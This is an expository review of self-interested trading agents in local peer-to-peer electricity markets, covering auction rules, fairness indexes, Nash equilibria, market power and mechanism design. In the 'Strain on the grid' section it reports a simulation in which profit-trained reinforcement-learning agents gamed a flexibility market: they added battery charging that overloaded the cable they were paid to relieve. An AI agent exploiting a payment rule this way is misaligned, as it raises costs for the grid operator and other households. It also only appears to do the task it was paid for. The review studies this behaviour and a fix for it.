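# Autonomous agents in peer-to-peer energy markets: fairness and divergence from the designer's objectives

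## How a local energy market works, and where agents' aims part from the designer's

In a local energy market, members of a neighbourhood or community trade electricity with each other. Most members are households, and some are small firms. These markets are usually set up because of rooftop solar power. On a sunny afternoon, some households produce more electricity than they use while their neighbours buy it at full price. Without a local market, both deal only with an electricity supplier, which pays much less for surplus electricity than it charges. Peer-to-peer trading lets them deal with each other, directly or through a shared platform, and share the difference between the two prices.

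Most people wouldn't trade every few minutes by hand, so software does it for them. A trading agent is a program that chooses bids, trades or battery use for one participant without asking each time. It serves that participant's interests, while the people who set the market's rules usually want a low total cost for everyone, a fair split of the savings, and a grid that stays within its limits. Agents that each serve one owner may or may not achieve those goals.

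### The participants and the price band

A consumer only uses electricity, while a prosumer is a household or firm that also produces it, usually with solar panels and sometimes a battery. The grid operator runs the local cables and transformers. An aggregator is a firm that pools many small consumers and producers and trades for them. *Conversational Demand Response* (2026) describes an aggregator that works through language models, which are AI systems that read and write text. The aggregator's agent looks for opportunities in market prices and sends requests to households. An agent in each home evaluates the request, explains the options to the resident and carries out what the resident approves.

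The designer is whoever sets the market's rules, whether that is the community itself, a platform, the grid operator or a regulator. These bodies have different duties. The review *Fairness for distribution network operations and planning* (de Carvalho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the grid operator as responsible for voltage and congestion. The regulator balances low cost against fairness, which includes protecting ordinary consumers from costs that prosumers shift onto them.

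A household pays its supplier the retail price for each kilowatt-hour (kWh) it buys and receives the feed-in tariff, which is normally much lower, for each kWh it exports. A local trade at any price between the two, a range called the price band, benefits both buyer and seller. *Market Strategy Evaluation for Prosumers in Local Electricity Markets* (Wagner, Bisson and Gehlhoff, 2026) puts the band at 8 to 36 cents (ct) per kWh for a simulated German neighbourhood.

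That figure leaves out network charges and taxes, which would narrow the band wherever they apply to local trades. With tariffs of 10 and 20 ct, a fee of 4 ct on each local kWh would leave 6 ct to share instead of 10. Households may also have different bands. Ruiz Irusta and Morales (2025), in *Distributionally Fair Peer-to-Peer Electricity Trading*, derive each household's price limits from its own supply contract, so some pairs of neighbours have no price that both would accept.

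The gains from trade are the money that all participants together save or earn compared with dealing only with the supplier. They depend on neighbours being different. In *Modelling the formation of peer-to-peer trading coalitions and prosumer participation incentives*, Zhang, Robu and colleagues (2023) point out that two households with the same equipment and working hours have their surpluses and shortages at the same times, so they have little to sell each other. Using data from two British trials, they calculated that 30% of households could realise 60% of the possible gains, and half could realise 80%.

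### One trading period

Most designs use a double auction, in which buyers and sellers both submit prices and a rule matches them. *PowerMarketJax* (Pan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) simulates one with 1,200 Belgian households that trade every 15 minutes.

In each trading period, the software first calculates how much energy a household needs to buy or can sell. It adds up the household's consumption and battery charging, then subtracts its solar output and battery discharge. A house whose panels produce 4 kW while it uses 1 kW and charges its battery at 1 kW has 2 kW left over, or 0.5 kWh to sell in a quarter of an hour. Pan and colleagues give their agents the exact figure, whereas a real household has to forecast it. In *Scalable Fairness Shaping with LLM-Guided Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Jadhav, Sevak and colleagues, 2025), which uses an hourly market, agents work from forecasts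 with an error of about 5%, and a seller may not offer more than the surplus it expects.

Each seller then bids the lowest price it will accept, and each buyer the highest price it will pay, both inside the band. An agent has data on its own battery, its own surplus or shortage, and the two supplier prices, but not on its neighbours' bids.

The market operator's program then ranks sellers from the lowest ask up and buyers from the highest bid down, and matches them in order for as long as the next buyer offers at least what the next seller asks. All matched participants trade at one common price, which markets set in different ways. Wagner and colleagues take the midpoint between the last ask and the last bid that traded. Pan and colleagues first narrow that range so that the price is no lower than the highest rejected bid and no higher than the lowest rejected ask, then take the midpoint.

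Finally, the supplier covers what neighbours did not trade. A seller exports whatever no neighbour bought and receives the feed-in tariff. A buyer whose bid failed still gets power, but pays the supplier's retail price for it.

### What the agents maximise

Researchers test three kinds of trading agent, and the owner's interest enters each of them in a different way.

A fixed-rule agent has no goal to maximise; it follows steps that a programmer wrote to lower the household's bill. In one of Wagner and colleagues' strategies, the household fills its battery first and offers the rest for sale. Sellers always ask 8 ct and buyers always bid 36 ct, so no trade fails over price and every trade settles at 22 ct. A more elaborate strategy moves the household's price by 2 ct at a time in response to the previous result. It also keeps stored power off the market when the last price was under 8.9 ct,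 because the battery loses about a tenth of the energy that passes through it.

A reinforcement-learning agent develops its strategy by trial and error. After each period it receives a numerical reward, and training makes the choices that raised the reward more likely. When several agents learn at once in the same market, the method is called multi-agent reinforcement learning. Pan and colleagues set the reward to the household's own profit, which for a household that mostly buys means a smaller bill. Their trained agents lowered the average daily net cost per household to between €0.69 and €0.77, from €1.20 under truthful bidding. Jadhav and colleagues begin with a similar reward, sales revenue minus spending, but warn that private profit motives "do not automatically align with community goals" and then add fairness terms to the reward.

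A language-model agent receives its goal as a sentence. In *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets*, Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub (2026) gave gpt-5-mini a short prompt with its role as buyer or seller, the two supplier prices, and its bids and rewards from the last ten rounds. They asked it for a bid "to maximize your surplus over future rounds" and included nothing about the neighbours' bills or the grid.

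### One household's bill and the designer's objective

The bill that an agent tries to lower is easy to write down. Let p be the local price, R the retail price and F the feed-in tariff. In Pan and colleagues' market, one household's bill for one period is

bill = p × (kWh bought locally − kWh sold locally) + R × (kWh bought from the supplier) − F × (kWh exported to the supplier) + battery wear

The local price p cancels out when the bills of all members are added up, because every kWh that one member buys locally is a kWh that another member sells. The total is what the community pays the supplier, minus what the supplier pays the community, plus the cost of battery wear. It depends on how much the members trade and when they use electricity, so p affects it only if it changes those quantities. For a single household, however, p can be the most important number in the bill.

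Behrunani, Irvine and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Fairness in Autonomous Peer-to-peer Energy Trading*, proved a version of this for energy hubs, which are sites with their own generation, heating and storage. Allowing trade cannot raise the hubs' total cost, because they can always trade nothing, but it can raise an individual hub's cost. In their simulation of three hubs, trading lowered the total cost by 2.5% at every local price they tried. A price of 0.10 Swiss francs, below the feed-in tariff of 0.12, left the exporting hub worse off than without trading. A price of 0.20 francs left the smallest hub worse off, because the grid fee pushed the cost of traded energy above the supplier's price of 0.22. They also proved that there is always some set of prices at which no hub loses.

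The designer therefore has to look beyond the sum. A general form of the designer's objective is

minimise: (sum of all bills) + μ × (unfairness of the gains)

subject to: voltage within its limits at every connection point, and the flow on every cable within its rating

Here a household's gain is its bill without the market minus its bill with it, and μ is a weight the designer chooses. Two parts of this objective, the other households' gains and the grid limits, do not appear in the agent's bill.

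Researchers build fairness into these markets in different ways. De Carvalho and colleagues note that fairness can also be a constraint, such as a minimum score on a fairness index. Ruiz Irusta and Morales make fairness the objective and cost the constraint. Their model evens out the amounts of electricity traded by groups with different levels of energy poverty (difficulty securing essentials such as heating). It lets each group's profit fall by no more than a set fraction. Behrunani and colleagues first let the hubs settle the quantities, then choose the prices that share the savings most evenly.

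Making a scheme fair may reduce the total benefit. A common measure of this loss is the price of fairness, which is the best achievable total benefit minus the fair scheme's total benefit, divided by the best achievable total. If changing the price p is enough to make the split fair and the traded quantities stay the same, the price of fairness is zero, because p cancels out of the total. It rises above zero when a fair outcome requires different trades.

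### A three-household example

Suppose the feed-in tariff is 10 ct/kWh and the retail price 20 ct/kWh, as in Lotfi and colleagues' simulation. One afternoon, a household has 6 kWh to spare and two neighbours need 2.5 kWh each. The household sells them 5 kWh and exports the remaining 1 kWh to the supplier. Each kWh traded locally gains the community 20 − 10 = 10 ct, so the total gain is 50 ct at any trading price between 10 and 20 ct/kWh.

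The price determines how the 50 ct is divided. The seller gains p − 10 on each kWh and a buyer gains 20 − p. At 15 ct, the midpoint of the band, they gain equally on each kWh, but the seller gains 25 ct in total and each buyer 12.5 ct because the seller trades twice as many kWh as either buyer. At 18 ct, the seller gains 40 ct and each buyer 5 ct. The price in Lotfi and colleagues' market of language-model agents reached that level after starting near 14 ct. All three gain the same 16.7 ct when the price is 13.3 ct.

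| Local price and trade | Seller's gain | Each buyer's gain | Total gain | Jain's index | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 ct, 5 kWh | 10 ct | 20 ct | 50 ct | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| 13.3 ct, 5 kWh | 16.7 ct | 16.7 ct | 50 ct | 1.00 | 0 |
| 15 ct, 5 kWh | 25 ct | 12.5 ct | 50 ct | 0.89 | 0.17 |
| 18 ct, 5 kWh | 40 ct | 5 ct | 50 ct | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| 20 ct, 4 kWh | 40 ct | 0 ct | 40 ct | 0.33 | 0.67 |

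### An unfair split, and how to measure it

The first way in which agents' aims part from the designer's is an unfair split: the community makes its full 50 ct, and one side takes most of it. Jain's index puts a number on this. For n households with gains g₁ to gₙ,

J = (g₁ + … + gₙ)² / (n × (g₁² + … + gₙ²))

*Fairly Extreme* (2023), a paper on sharing power cuts evenly, explains that Jain's index equals 1 when all households gain equally and 1/n when one of n households gets the entire gain. In the example, the index is 50² / (3 × (25² + 12.5² + 12.5²)) = 0.89 at a price of 15 ct and 0.51 at 18 ct.

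The Gini coefficient compares every household with every other:

G = (sum of |gᵢ − gⱼ| over all i and j) / (2 × n² × average gain)

The Gini coefficient is 0 when all gains are equal and moves towards 1 as one household takes a larger share. It cannot reach 1 in a small group; with three households the maximum is 0.67, the value in the last row of the table. *Fairly Extreme* uses a version with n − 1 in the denominator, which can reach 1, so Gini values for small communities are comparable only between papers that use the same formula.

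Behrunani and colleagues measure fairness as equal cost reduction. Each member's reduction is the saving as a share of the bill it would otherwise have paid,

dᵢ = (bill without trading − bill with trading) / (bill without trading)

and their unfairness measure is the sum of the squared differences between each dᵢ and the average. It is zero when every member saves the same percentage. Suppose that over the whole day the seller would owe 100 ct without the market and each buyer 200 ct. Sharing 50 ct in proportion gives each of them a 10% reduction, which means 10 ct for the seller and 20 ct for each buyer, and a price of 12 ct. The formula needs a period over which every bill is positive. For the afternoon alone it would give nonsense for the seller, who would have earned 60 ct from exports and had no bill to reduce.

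In one street, a fair price could mean 12, 13.3 or 15 ct, depending on whether the designer wants equal percentages, equal sums or an equal split of each kWh. The designer could also pay members according to what they contribute, often using the Shapley value, a game theory formula based on what each member's participation adds. The choice is political as much as technical, and an agent's bill doesn't show which option to choose.

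### Lost trade

Both Jain's index and the Gini coefficient measure how evenly gains are shared, regardless of their size. Three households that gain 1 ct each get the same perfect score as three that gain 16.7 ct each. A designer who watches only these measures could miss a second divergence, lost trade, in which the community earns less than it could.

If the seller in the example offers only 4 kWh to the neighbours and exports the other 2, the buyers still want 5 kWh between them, so they compete and the price can rise to 20 ct. The seller then gains 40 ct, 15 ct more than at 15 ct per kWh. The buyers gain nothing, and the total gain falls to 40 ct. The missing 10 ct goes to the supplier, which buys an extra kWh at 10 ct and sells one to a neighbour at 20 ct.

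Whether a seller profits from holding back power depends on the clearing rule. Suppose the seller asks 10 ct and both buyers bid 20. Under Pan and colleagues' rule, an offer of 6 kWh leaves power unsold, so the price falls to the seller's ask of 10 ct and the seller gains nothing. An offer of 4 kWh leaves demand unmet, so the price rises to 20 ct. Under Wagner and colleagues' midpoint rule, the price is 15 ct in both cases, so holding back costs the seller 5 ct. However, a seller can raise the midpoint price to 19 ct by asking 18 ct instead of 10, as long as the buyers keep bidding 20.

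Trade can also fail without any such plan. If the seller asks 17 ct and the buyers bid 16 ct, each hoping for a slightly better deal, they trade nothing and lose the full 50 ct.

A local market can trade more energy and still split the gains less evenly. Wagner and colleagues simulated 33 households on a summer day and compared a strategy that always bids at the edges of the price band with their most elaborate adaptive one. The adaptive strategy lowered the average price from 22 to 12.7 ct and raised the traded volume from 45.5 to 51.4 kWh. The community's gain from the market rose by €1.67, to €14.40. Households without solar panels gained 41 ct more each, those with panels gained 7 to 23 ct less, and the spread between household types roughly doubled. The adaptive strategy also ran the batteries differently, so prices alone do not explain the result. On a spring day, bidding at the edges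 gave the larger total gain. All households used the same strategy in each run, so the simulations do not show what happens when neighbours use different software.

### Strain on the grid

None of the three households' bills accounts for the cable. A local trade is a financial arrangement, and physics determines where the electricity flows. Ruiz Irusta and Morales observe that two households can trade with little or no physical connection between them, as long as the total flows respect the network's limits. Their model checks voltages before it approves any trades. Wagner and colleagues place their households on a standard test network but don't enforce its limits, and Pan and colleagues' peer-to-peer market doesn't include cables. The savings in those two simulations assume that the grid can carry whatever the agents agree to trade.

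Agents can strain the grid because batteries that respond to the same price tend to charge together. In some markets, agents can also profit from the strain. Pan and colleagues simulated a separate flexibility market, in which a grid operator pays aggregators to relieve an overloaded cable. The aggregators' agents were trained only on their own profit, and they were paid for relieving the cable but not penalized for loading it. Without breaking any rules, they learned to schedule more battery charging, which increased the load on the cable and the amount of relief the operator had to buy. With 24 aggregators and one of the learning methods, the share of hours in which the operator bought relief rose from 5.0% to 18.7%. Once the researchers excluded the extra charging from the baseline that determines the need for relief, both the purchases and the agents' earnings dropped sharply.

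Grid limits also affect fairness. When the grid cannot take all the solar power on offer, the operator makes some households export less. De Carvalho and colleagues report that those far from the substation tend to lose most because of the network's layout. *Fair Dynamic Operating Envelopes using Distributed Multi-Period Optimal Power Flow* (2026) applies the same two indexes to this problem, using Jain's index for the share of each household's available solar power that the grid accepts and the Gini coefficient for the energy each household has to give up.

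A designer who sees only the bids may be unable to tell a full cable from a strategic seller. If the grid in the example let the seller send out only 4 kWh, the neighbours would again compete for too little power and the community would again gain 40 ct.

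## Game theory: what self-interested trading agents do

Whether a seller gains by holding power back depends on how its neighbours bid, and their best bids depend on what the seller does. Game theory is the mathematics of such situations. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no participant can gain by changing only its own strategy. An agent that could still lower its owner's bill by bidding differently has a reason to change, so a stable market should be at or near an equilibrium. An equilibrium need not be fair or efficient, and many markets have more than one.

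### The k-double auction

Researchers often analyse a version of the double auction called the k-double auction. It ranks and matches bids and asks like other double auctions, and sets the common price from the marginal pair, the last buyer and seller to trade:

price = k × marginal bid + (1 − k) × marginal ask

The designer fixes k, a number between 0 and 1, in advance. The price is the marginal bid at k = 1, the marginal ask at k = 0, and the midpoint between them at k = 0.5.

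Suppose four buyers want 1 kWh each and bid 19, 17, 14 and 11 ct, while four sellers with 1 kWh each ask 10, 13, 16 and 18 ct. The first two pairs trade. The third and fourth pairs don't, because the buyer bids less than the seller asks. The marginal pair is the buyer at 17 ct and the seller at 13 ct, so with k = 0.5 the price is 15 ct. Under the tariffs of the three-household example, 10 and 20 ct, each of the two failed pairs misses a joint gain of 10 ct.

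### When supply equals demand

Now take twenty buyers who need 1 kWh each and twenty sellers with 1 kWh each, under the same tariffs, and suppose that all forty quote 17 ct. They all trade at 17 ct. To check whether this is an equilibrium, change one quote at a time:

- A buyer who bids 16 ct is below every ask, fails to trade and pays the supplier 20 ct.
- A buyer who bids 18 ct still pays 17 ct, because the marginal bid is still 17 ct.
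- A seller who asks 18 ct is above every bid and has to export for 10 ct.
- A seller who asks 16 ct still receives 17 ct.

If all buyers and sellers bid the same price p, between the feed-in tariff F and the retail price R, none of them can gain by bidding differently. A buyer who bids less has to buy from the grid and loses R − p on each kWh, and a seller who asks more has to sell to the grid and loses p − F. Every price in this band is therefore an equilibrium. With a retail price of 20 ct and a feed-in tariff of 10 ct, a price of 17 ct gives buyers a gain of 3 ct per kWh and sellers 7 ct, while a price of 12 ct gives buyers 8 ct and sellers 2 ct. The total gain on 20 kWh is 200 ct in both cases, so self-interest does not determine which price is fair.

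The designer can't determine how the gains from trade are split by choosing k either. When the marginal bid and the marginal ask are both p, the formula gives a price of p for every value of k. Choosing k = 0.5 splits the gain on each kWh evenly if buyers bid their real limit of 20 ct and sellers ask theirs of 10 ct, but those quotes are not an equilibrium. A single buyer who lowers its bid to 11 ct still trades, becomes the marginal buyer and lowers the price from 15 to 10.5 ct.

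The auction also has an equilibrium without any trade. If all sellers ask 20 ct and all buyers bid 10 ct, a buyer who raises the bid to 20 ct trades at 20 ct, which is no better than buying from the supplier. A seller who lowers the ask to 10 ct gains nothing either. The households therefore lose the whole 200 ct gain from trade.

*Auction Design through Multi-Agent Learning in Peer-to-Peer Energy Trading* (Zhao, Feng and Liu, 2021) found that any price in the band is an equilibrium when supply equals demand. It describes the midpoint as a focal point, an option that people tend to settle on because it stands out. In its simulation with tariffs of 5 and 11 ct, learning agents settled near 8 ct, but this does not prove that the midpoint is the only equilibrium. The analysis assumes a single round, tariffs that everyone knows, and sellers and buyers who state their true quantities. Some work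 on these markets nevertheless treats the midpoint as the equilibrium price, including that of Lotfi and colleagues, who cite this paper. They set supply equal to demand, so when the price among their language-model traders rose to 18 ct, it moved through prices that could all be equilibria.

### When supply and demand differ

If one more seller joins, neighbours want 20 kWh and sellers offer 21. When everyone quotes 15 ct, one seller has to export its kWh for 10 ct, and none of them knows who it will be. A seller who asks 14.9 ct is sure to trade and still receives 15 ct, because the marginal quotes have not moved. Every seller therefore gains by undercutting the others until the price reaches 10 ct, where a local sale earns no more than an export. If there is one seller fewer than buyers, the buyers outbid one another in the same way until the price reaches 20 ct. Zhao, Feng and Liu also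 find that the price falls to the feed-in tariff when there is excess supply and rises to the retail price when there is excess demand.

| Sellers, with 20 buyers | Equilibrium price | Sellers' total gain | Buyers' total gain | Community's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 10 ct | 0 ct | 200 ct | 200 ct |
| 20 | any from 10 to 20 ct | 0 to 200 ct | 200 to 0 ct | 200 ct |
| 19 | 20 ct | 190 ct | 0 ct | 190 ct |

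On a street of forty homes, adding or removing two solar roofs decides who receives almost the entire gain from trading. In a market that clears every 15 minutes, a passing cloud can have the same effect. These shifts don't necessarily even out over time, because panels on one street produce at the same hours. A household with panels and no battery tends to sell when power is plentiful and the price is low, while one with a battery can wait to sell until the evening, when power is short and the price is high.

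### Why holding back pays

Undercutting keeps the price down only if the other sellers can cover the demand when one drops out. With 21 sellers offering 1 kWh each, the remaining 20 can. Suppose instead that one household has 10 of the 21 kWh in its battery and eleven others have 1 kWh each. If the large household offers everything and the price falls to 10 ct, it gains nothing. If it offers only 8 kWh, buyers who want 20 kWh compete for 19, and the price rises to 20 ct. The large household gains 80 ct and still has 2 kWh in its battery. The eleven small sellers gain 110 ct between them without changing their offers. The buyers lose the 200 ct they would have gained, while the community's total gain falls by only 10 ct.

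A designer can avoid the jump by replacing bids with a formula that sets the price. *Verifiable Settlement and Pricing for Local Energy Markets* (Fabi and Leloup, 2026) compares three formulas that use a community's total supply and demand to set one price for sellers and one for buyers. For given quantities, all three produce the same total gain, (R − F) times the smaller of supply and demand.

Quantities may change, however. Under the supply-demand ratio rule, one of the formulas, sellers receive 20 / (1 + y) ct per kWh when the grid tariffs are 10 and 20 ct, where y is supply divided by demand, up to y = 1. The price falls from 20 ct when supply is scarce to 10 ct when it covers demand. Suppose neighbours want 10 kWh and a single household could supply all of it. If it offers 10 kWh, it receives 10 ct per kWh and gains nothing over selling to the grid. If it offers 5 kWh, it receives 13.3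 ct per kWh and gains 16.7 ct in total. Its best offer is about 4.1 kWh, which gains it 17.2 ct but cuts the community's total gain from 100 to 41 ct.

Economists know this behaviour as Cournot competition, after the nineteenth-century model in which firms choose quantities and the price follows. A seller that is large enough to move the price doesn't value another kWh at the price p. It values it at

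p + (kWh it already sells) × (change in price caused by one more kWh)

The second term is negative, so the seller sells less than one who takes the price as given. *Market Power and Platform Design in Decentralized Electricity Trading* (Eschenbaum and Greber, 2026) proves that households with batteries limit their sales in this way when the sellers' price falls as exports rise. A household that expects its evening sales to lower the evening price also stores less power during the day.

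Eschenbaum and Greber then estimated the size of the effect by training a neural network to run each household's battery. The community's cost of trading with the outside grid was about 6% higher when households took their influence on prices into account than when they ignored it, mainly because batteries discharged less in the evening. Most of the difference disappeared once three households owned the storage instead of one. Letting agents see past prices improved results when households ignored their influence on prices, but more than doubled the cost of strategic behaviour. Still, a household with neither panels nor a battery saved about 40% of its yearly bill by joining the platform, and strategic behaviour reduced that saving by about 8%.

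The choice of formula mattered more than most other factors. The mid-market rate, which values every locally matched kWh at the middle of the band, almost removed the incentive to hold back. In the example above, the single seller would gain 5 ct on each kWh and offer all ten. Eschenbaum and Greber note as a drawback that this rule also removes the incentive to use batteries purely for buying at one hour and selling at another. The price does not respond to scarcity, so it gives battery owners no reason to relieve it.

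### Limits that households share

When households share a cable, each can send out only as much power as the others leave capacity for. Game theorists call this a generalised game because, unlike in an ordinary game, each player's options depend on what the others do. Its solution is a generalised Nash equilibrium, in which no participant can gain by changing its own strategy within the capacity the others leave.

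Suppose two sellers share a cable with room for 4 kWh in the next hour, and each has 4 kWh to send. The first gains 8 ct per kWh sent. The second gains only 3 ct, because it could store the power and use it in the evening. The community gains 32 ct if the first seller fills the cable and 12 ct if the second does. Both outcomes are equilibria, as is any division of the 4 kWh between them, because neither seller can send more once the cable is full.

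In these equilibria, one more kWh of room on the cable would be worth 8 ct to the first seller and 3 ct to the second. Economists call these amounts shadow prices. A variational equilibrium is a generalised equilibrium in which everyone has the same shadow price for a shared limit, as if the operator sold room on the cable at one price. At 5 ct per kWh, the first seller buys all the room and the second buys none, which gives the largest total gain but divides it unequally. The first seller keeps 12 ct, the second gets nothing from the cable, and the operator collects 20 ct that the designer could return to the members.

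Le Cadre, Jacquot and colleagues (2018), in *Peer-to-Peer Electricity Market Analysis*, applied these concepts to households that trade directly with one another. The shared limit in their model is that a household cannot buy more from a neighbour than the neighbour agrees to sell to it. They proved that the variational equilibria are exactly the outcomes a central operator would choose to maximise total welfare. They also considered it very unlikely that every pair of households would arrive at the same value for a trade without a market that sets one price, because each agent works out a value from its own data and there are too few trades for the differences to disappear. Line capacity also limits trades in their model, and they suggest a market for that capacity as one way to bring the values together.

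Later researchers have kept this approach. *Learning to Clear Peer-to-Peer Energy Markets* (2026) models trading as a generalised game with the same condition on agreements. *Operationally-Safe Peer-to-Peer Energy Trading in Distribution Grids* (2021) adds the grid operator as a player that handles the network's physical variables, and uses an algorithm to search for a variational equilibrium. Both depend on agents following a procedure that leads to a common price. Selfish agents negotiating on their own may stop at any other equilibrium.

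### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy measures how much a community can lose in this way. It is the best achievable total gain divided by the total gain in the worst equilibrium, so a value of 1 means that self-interest causes no loss. In the cable example it is 32 / 12 ≈ 2.7. For the k-double auction with equal supply and demand, it has no finite value, because the worst equilibrium has no trade.

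When the seller in the three-household example holds back 2 kWh, the community gains 40 ct instead of 50 ct, a ratio of 50 / 40 = 1.25. This ratio is the price of anarchy only if that outcome is the worst equilibrium. But a seller that can offer any amount would not stop at 4 kWh, because it gains more by offering 4.9 kWh as long as the buyers keep bidding 20 ct. The total gain is then 49 ct and the ratio is only 1.02, yet the seller takes the entire gain. A designer therefore cannot judge fairness from a price of anarchy close to 1.

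Le Cadre and colleagues calculated the ratio for a network of three nodes, with one conventional generator and two prosumers. The best total welfare was 378.3 and the worst equilibrium they found reached 255.5, a ratio of 1.48. They searched only a sample of equilibria, so the true ratio may be higher. They describe the welfare loss as possibly more than 50%, but it is 32% by their own figures. The line between the two prosumers was full in every equilibrium they found. It was also full in the best outcome, though in the opposite direction to the worst equilibrium, so a full line doesn't by itself show that anything has gone wrong.

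*Approximately Socially-Optimal Decentralized Coalition Formation* (Chau, Elbassioni and Zhou, 2020) proves limits on the loss that hold in every possible case. It studies households that form small groups, run their panels and batteries together and split the joint bill. It uses a stricter kind of equilibrium, in which no set of households could all gain by breaking away together. The strong price of anarchy is the ratio of the total bill in the worst such equilibrium to the lowest possible total bill.

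With groups of at most K households, the ratio can be as large as K under an arbitrary rule for splitting bills. Chau and colleagues showed that, if a larger group never has a smaller bill, the ratio grows only with the logarithm of K under three common rules: equal shares of the bill, shares in proportion to what each household would pay alone, and equal savings for all. They also proved that the ratio grows at least this fast under any rule whose stable groupings a computer can find in reasonable time, under the standard assumption in computer science that P ≠ NP. The bound gives only a rate of growth, so it can't be used to calculate the loss on a particular street.

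When two households split their joint saving equally, each prefers the partner with whom that saving is largest, but the resulting pairs may not maximise the community's total saving. If A and B would save €10 together, A and C €9, B and D €9, and C and D nothing, then A and B pair up and the total saving is €10. Pairing A with C and B with D would save €18.

Chau and colleagues tested the rules on data from 31 households with solar panels and batteries on Bruny Island in Tasmania. When households formed pairs and split the savings equally, the calculated bill was $1,672.1, against a minimum of $1,594.4. Chau and colleagues call this very close to the optimum, and the bill is only 1.05 times the minimum. However, the households saved $247.5 out of a possible $325.2, missing 24%. With groups of three, they missed 14%. Splitting the bill equally gave the worst results of the three rules.

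The loss usually shrinks as more households compete. In the textbook Cournot model with linear demand and no other costs, n equal sellers together offer n / (n + 1) of the efficient amount and achieve 1 − 1 / (n + 1)² of the maximum total benefit. That is 75% with one seller, 94% with three and 99% with nine, which fits the sharp drop in the loss that Eschenbaum and Greber found with three storage owners. Chen, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *An Energy Sharing Game with Generalized Demand Bidding*, proved that the equilibrium under their own market rule approaches the maximum total benefit as the number of prosumers grows. *The Welfare Gap of Strategic Storage* (2026) contains a similar proof for identical batteries and linear demand. A real street may have a few large batteries and many small ones, in which case the number of households is a poor measure of competition.

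Fabi and Leloup looked for near-equilibria among ten households with simulated consumption. In a near-equilibrium, no household can gain more than a small amount by changing only its own plan. The ones they found achieved 83 to 88% of the extra gain available to a planner who controls every household's consumption and storage. Their method may have missed worse ones, so the loss could exceed 17% of that gain.

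### What the proofs assume

The simple results for the k-double auction assume that every household knows the others' tariffs. If households have different supply contracts, a buyer doesn't know how low a seller would go, and may bid less than the seller asks even when both would gain from trading. One response is a truthful mechanism, under which a household does best by reporting its real price limits. Neighbours who meet in the same auction every 15 minutes can also keep prices high together, because each expects that undercutting today will bring lower prices tomorrow. An analysis of a single round can't capture this.

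A proof that an equilibrium exists doesn't show that agents will reach it. Eschenbaum and Greber proved that their market has an approximate equilibrium even when each household's consumption and battery level are private. Their proof doesn't show how agents would find an equilibrium or which one they would choose if there are several.

Zhao and Liu (2020) conclude in *Multi-Agent Learning in Double-side Auctions for Peer-to-peer Energy Trading* that agents could not compute the exact equilibrium of a repeated auction because the assumptions it requires are too strong. Each agent would need a plan for every possible history of the market and would have to update its beliefs about every neighbour's payoffs after each round. The set of participants may also change from day to day, and people may not even know their own payoffs, such as how much more it is worth to them to run the dishwasher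 at 8 pm than at 11 pm.

They propose agents that aim for a good enough strategy instead. Each agent tries different prices, remembers what each one earned, and increasingly picks those that did well. Mathematicians have proved that such methods work for a single learner in an unchanging environment, but in a market the other agents are learning too. The overall mix of bids can still settle down when there are very many agents. Zhao and Liu point out that this steady state is generally not a Nash equilibrium, because an individual agent may still gain by changing its bid.

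## Market rules designed to make self-interested trading truthful or fair

A designer who dislikes a market's equilibria can change the rules, which economists call mechanism design. A mechanism is a rule that turns participants' reports, such as bids and quantities, into trades and payments. The designer looks for a mechanism that produces the outcome the community wants even though each agent serves only its owner.

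### Four demands that conflict

Economists usually ask four things of a mechanism:

- It is efficient: every trade that would create a gain takes place.
- It is truthful: each participant does best by reporting its real costs and values. In the strong version this holds whatever the others report. In the weaker, Bayesian version it holds on average, as long as the others are honest too.
- Nobody loses by joining, compared with dealing only with the supplier.
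- It needs no outside money, because buyers' payments cover what sellers receive.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that two-sided trade cannot, in general, be truthful, efficient, voluntary and free of outside subsidy all at once. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) states the result for one buyer and one seller who each know their own value for a good but not the other's. If the two values are independent and their possible ranges overlap, no mechanism meets all four conditions, even if honesty only has to be each trader's best strategy when the other is honest. A buyer will admit to a high value only if doing so doesn't raise the price too much, and a seller will admit to a low cost only if doing so doesn't lower the price too much. Giving both traders enough money to keep them honest would take more than the trade's total gains.

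*Two-Stage Mechanism Design for Electric Vehicle Charging with Day-Ahead Reservations* (2025) states that the theorem requires the range of the seller's possible costs and the range of the buyer's possible values to share more than an endpoint. If costs lie between 10 and 14 ct and values between 16 and 20 ct, a price of 15 ct is acceptable to every possible seller and buyer, and the theorem does not apply.

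### When the theorem matters on a street

Suppose every household can buy from the supplier at 20 ct/kWh and sell to it at 10 ct, and everyone knows this. No household has a private price to misreport, so the organiser can post a price of 15 ct without asking for bids. Every possible local trade takes place, buyers and sellers both gain, and buyers pay exactly what sellers receive.

The mid-market rate that Fabi and Leloup describe works this way for locally matched energy and pays all sellers the same average price. If sellers export 6 kWh and neighbours use 5, the sellers earn 5 × 15 + 1 × 10 = 85 ct, or 14.2 ct/kWh.

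The conflict returns when households have private costs. Selling from a battery wears it down, and the owner may want the energy later. *Simplifying Preference Elicitation in Local Energy Markets* (Singhal and Mitridati, 2025) models an electric car owner whose costs include discomfort that grows as the battery's charge moves away from the level the owner wants. Only the owner knows how much money would make up for that discomfort. A buyer who can run the washing machine tomorrow may value a kWh today at less than the retail price.

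Suppose a seller's cost and a buyer's value are each equally likely to lie anywhere between 10 and 20 ct. If both were known, the pair would gain 1.67 ct per kWh on average, counting cases in which they should not trade as zero. A posted price of 15 ct achieves 1.25 ct, or 75% of that, because it prevents trades such as one between a seller with a cost of 16 ct and a buyer with a value of 19 ct. The best mechanism that meets the other three demands lets them trade only if the value exceeds the cost by at least 2.5 ct, and achieves 1.41 ct, or 84%. Myerson and Satterthwaite also worked out this type of mechanism, which Blumrosen and Dobzinski (2016) call the "second best" in *(Almost) Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*.

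The problem is easier when only one side has private costs. If only sellers have them and every buyer would otherwise pay the supplier 20 ct, the organiser can post a price of 20 ct. Every seller with a lower cost then trades, and the mechanism meets all four demands. The buyers gain nothing, however, so a mechanism can meet all four demands and still be unfair.

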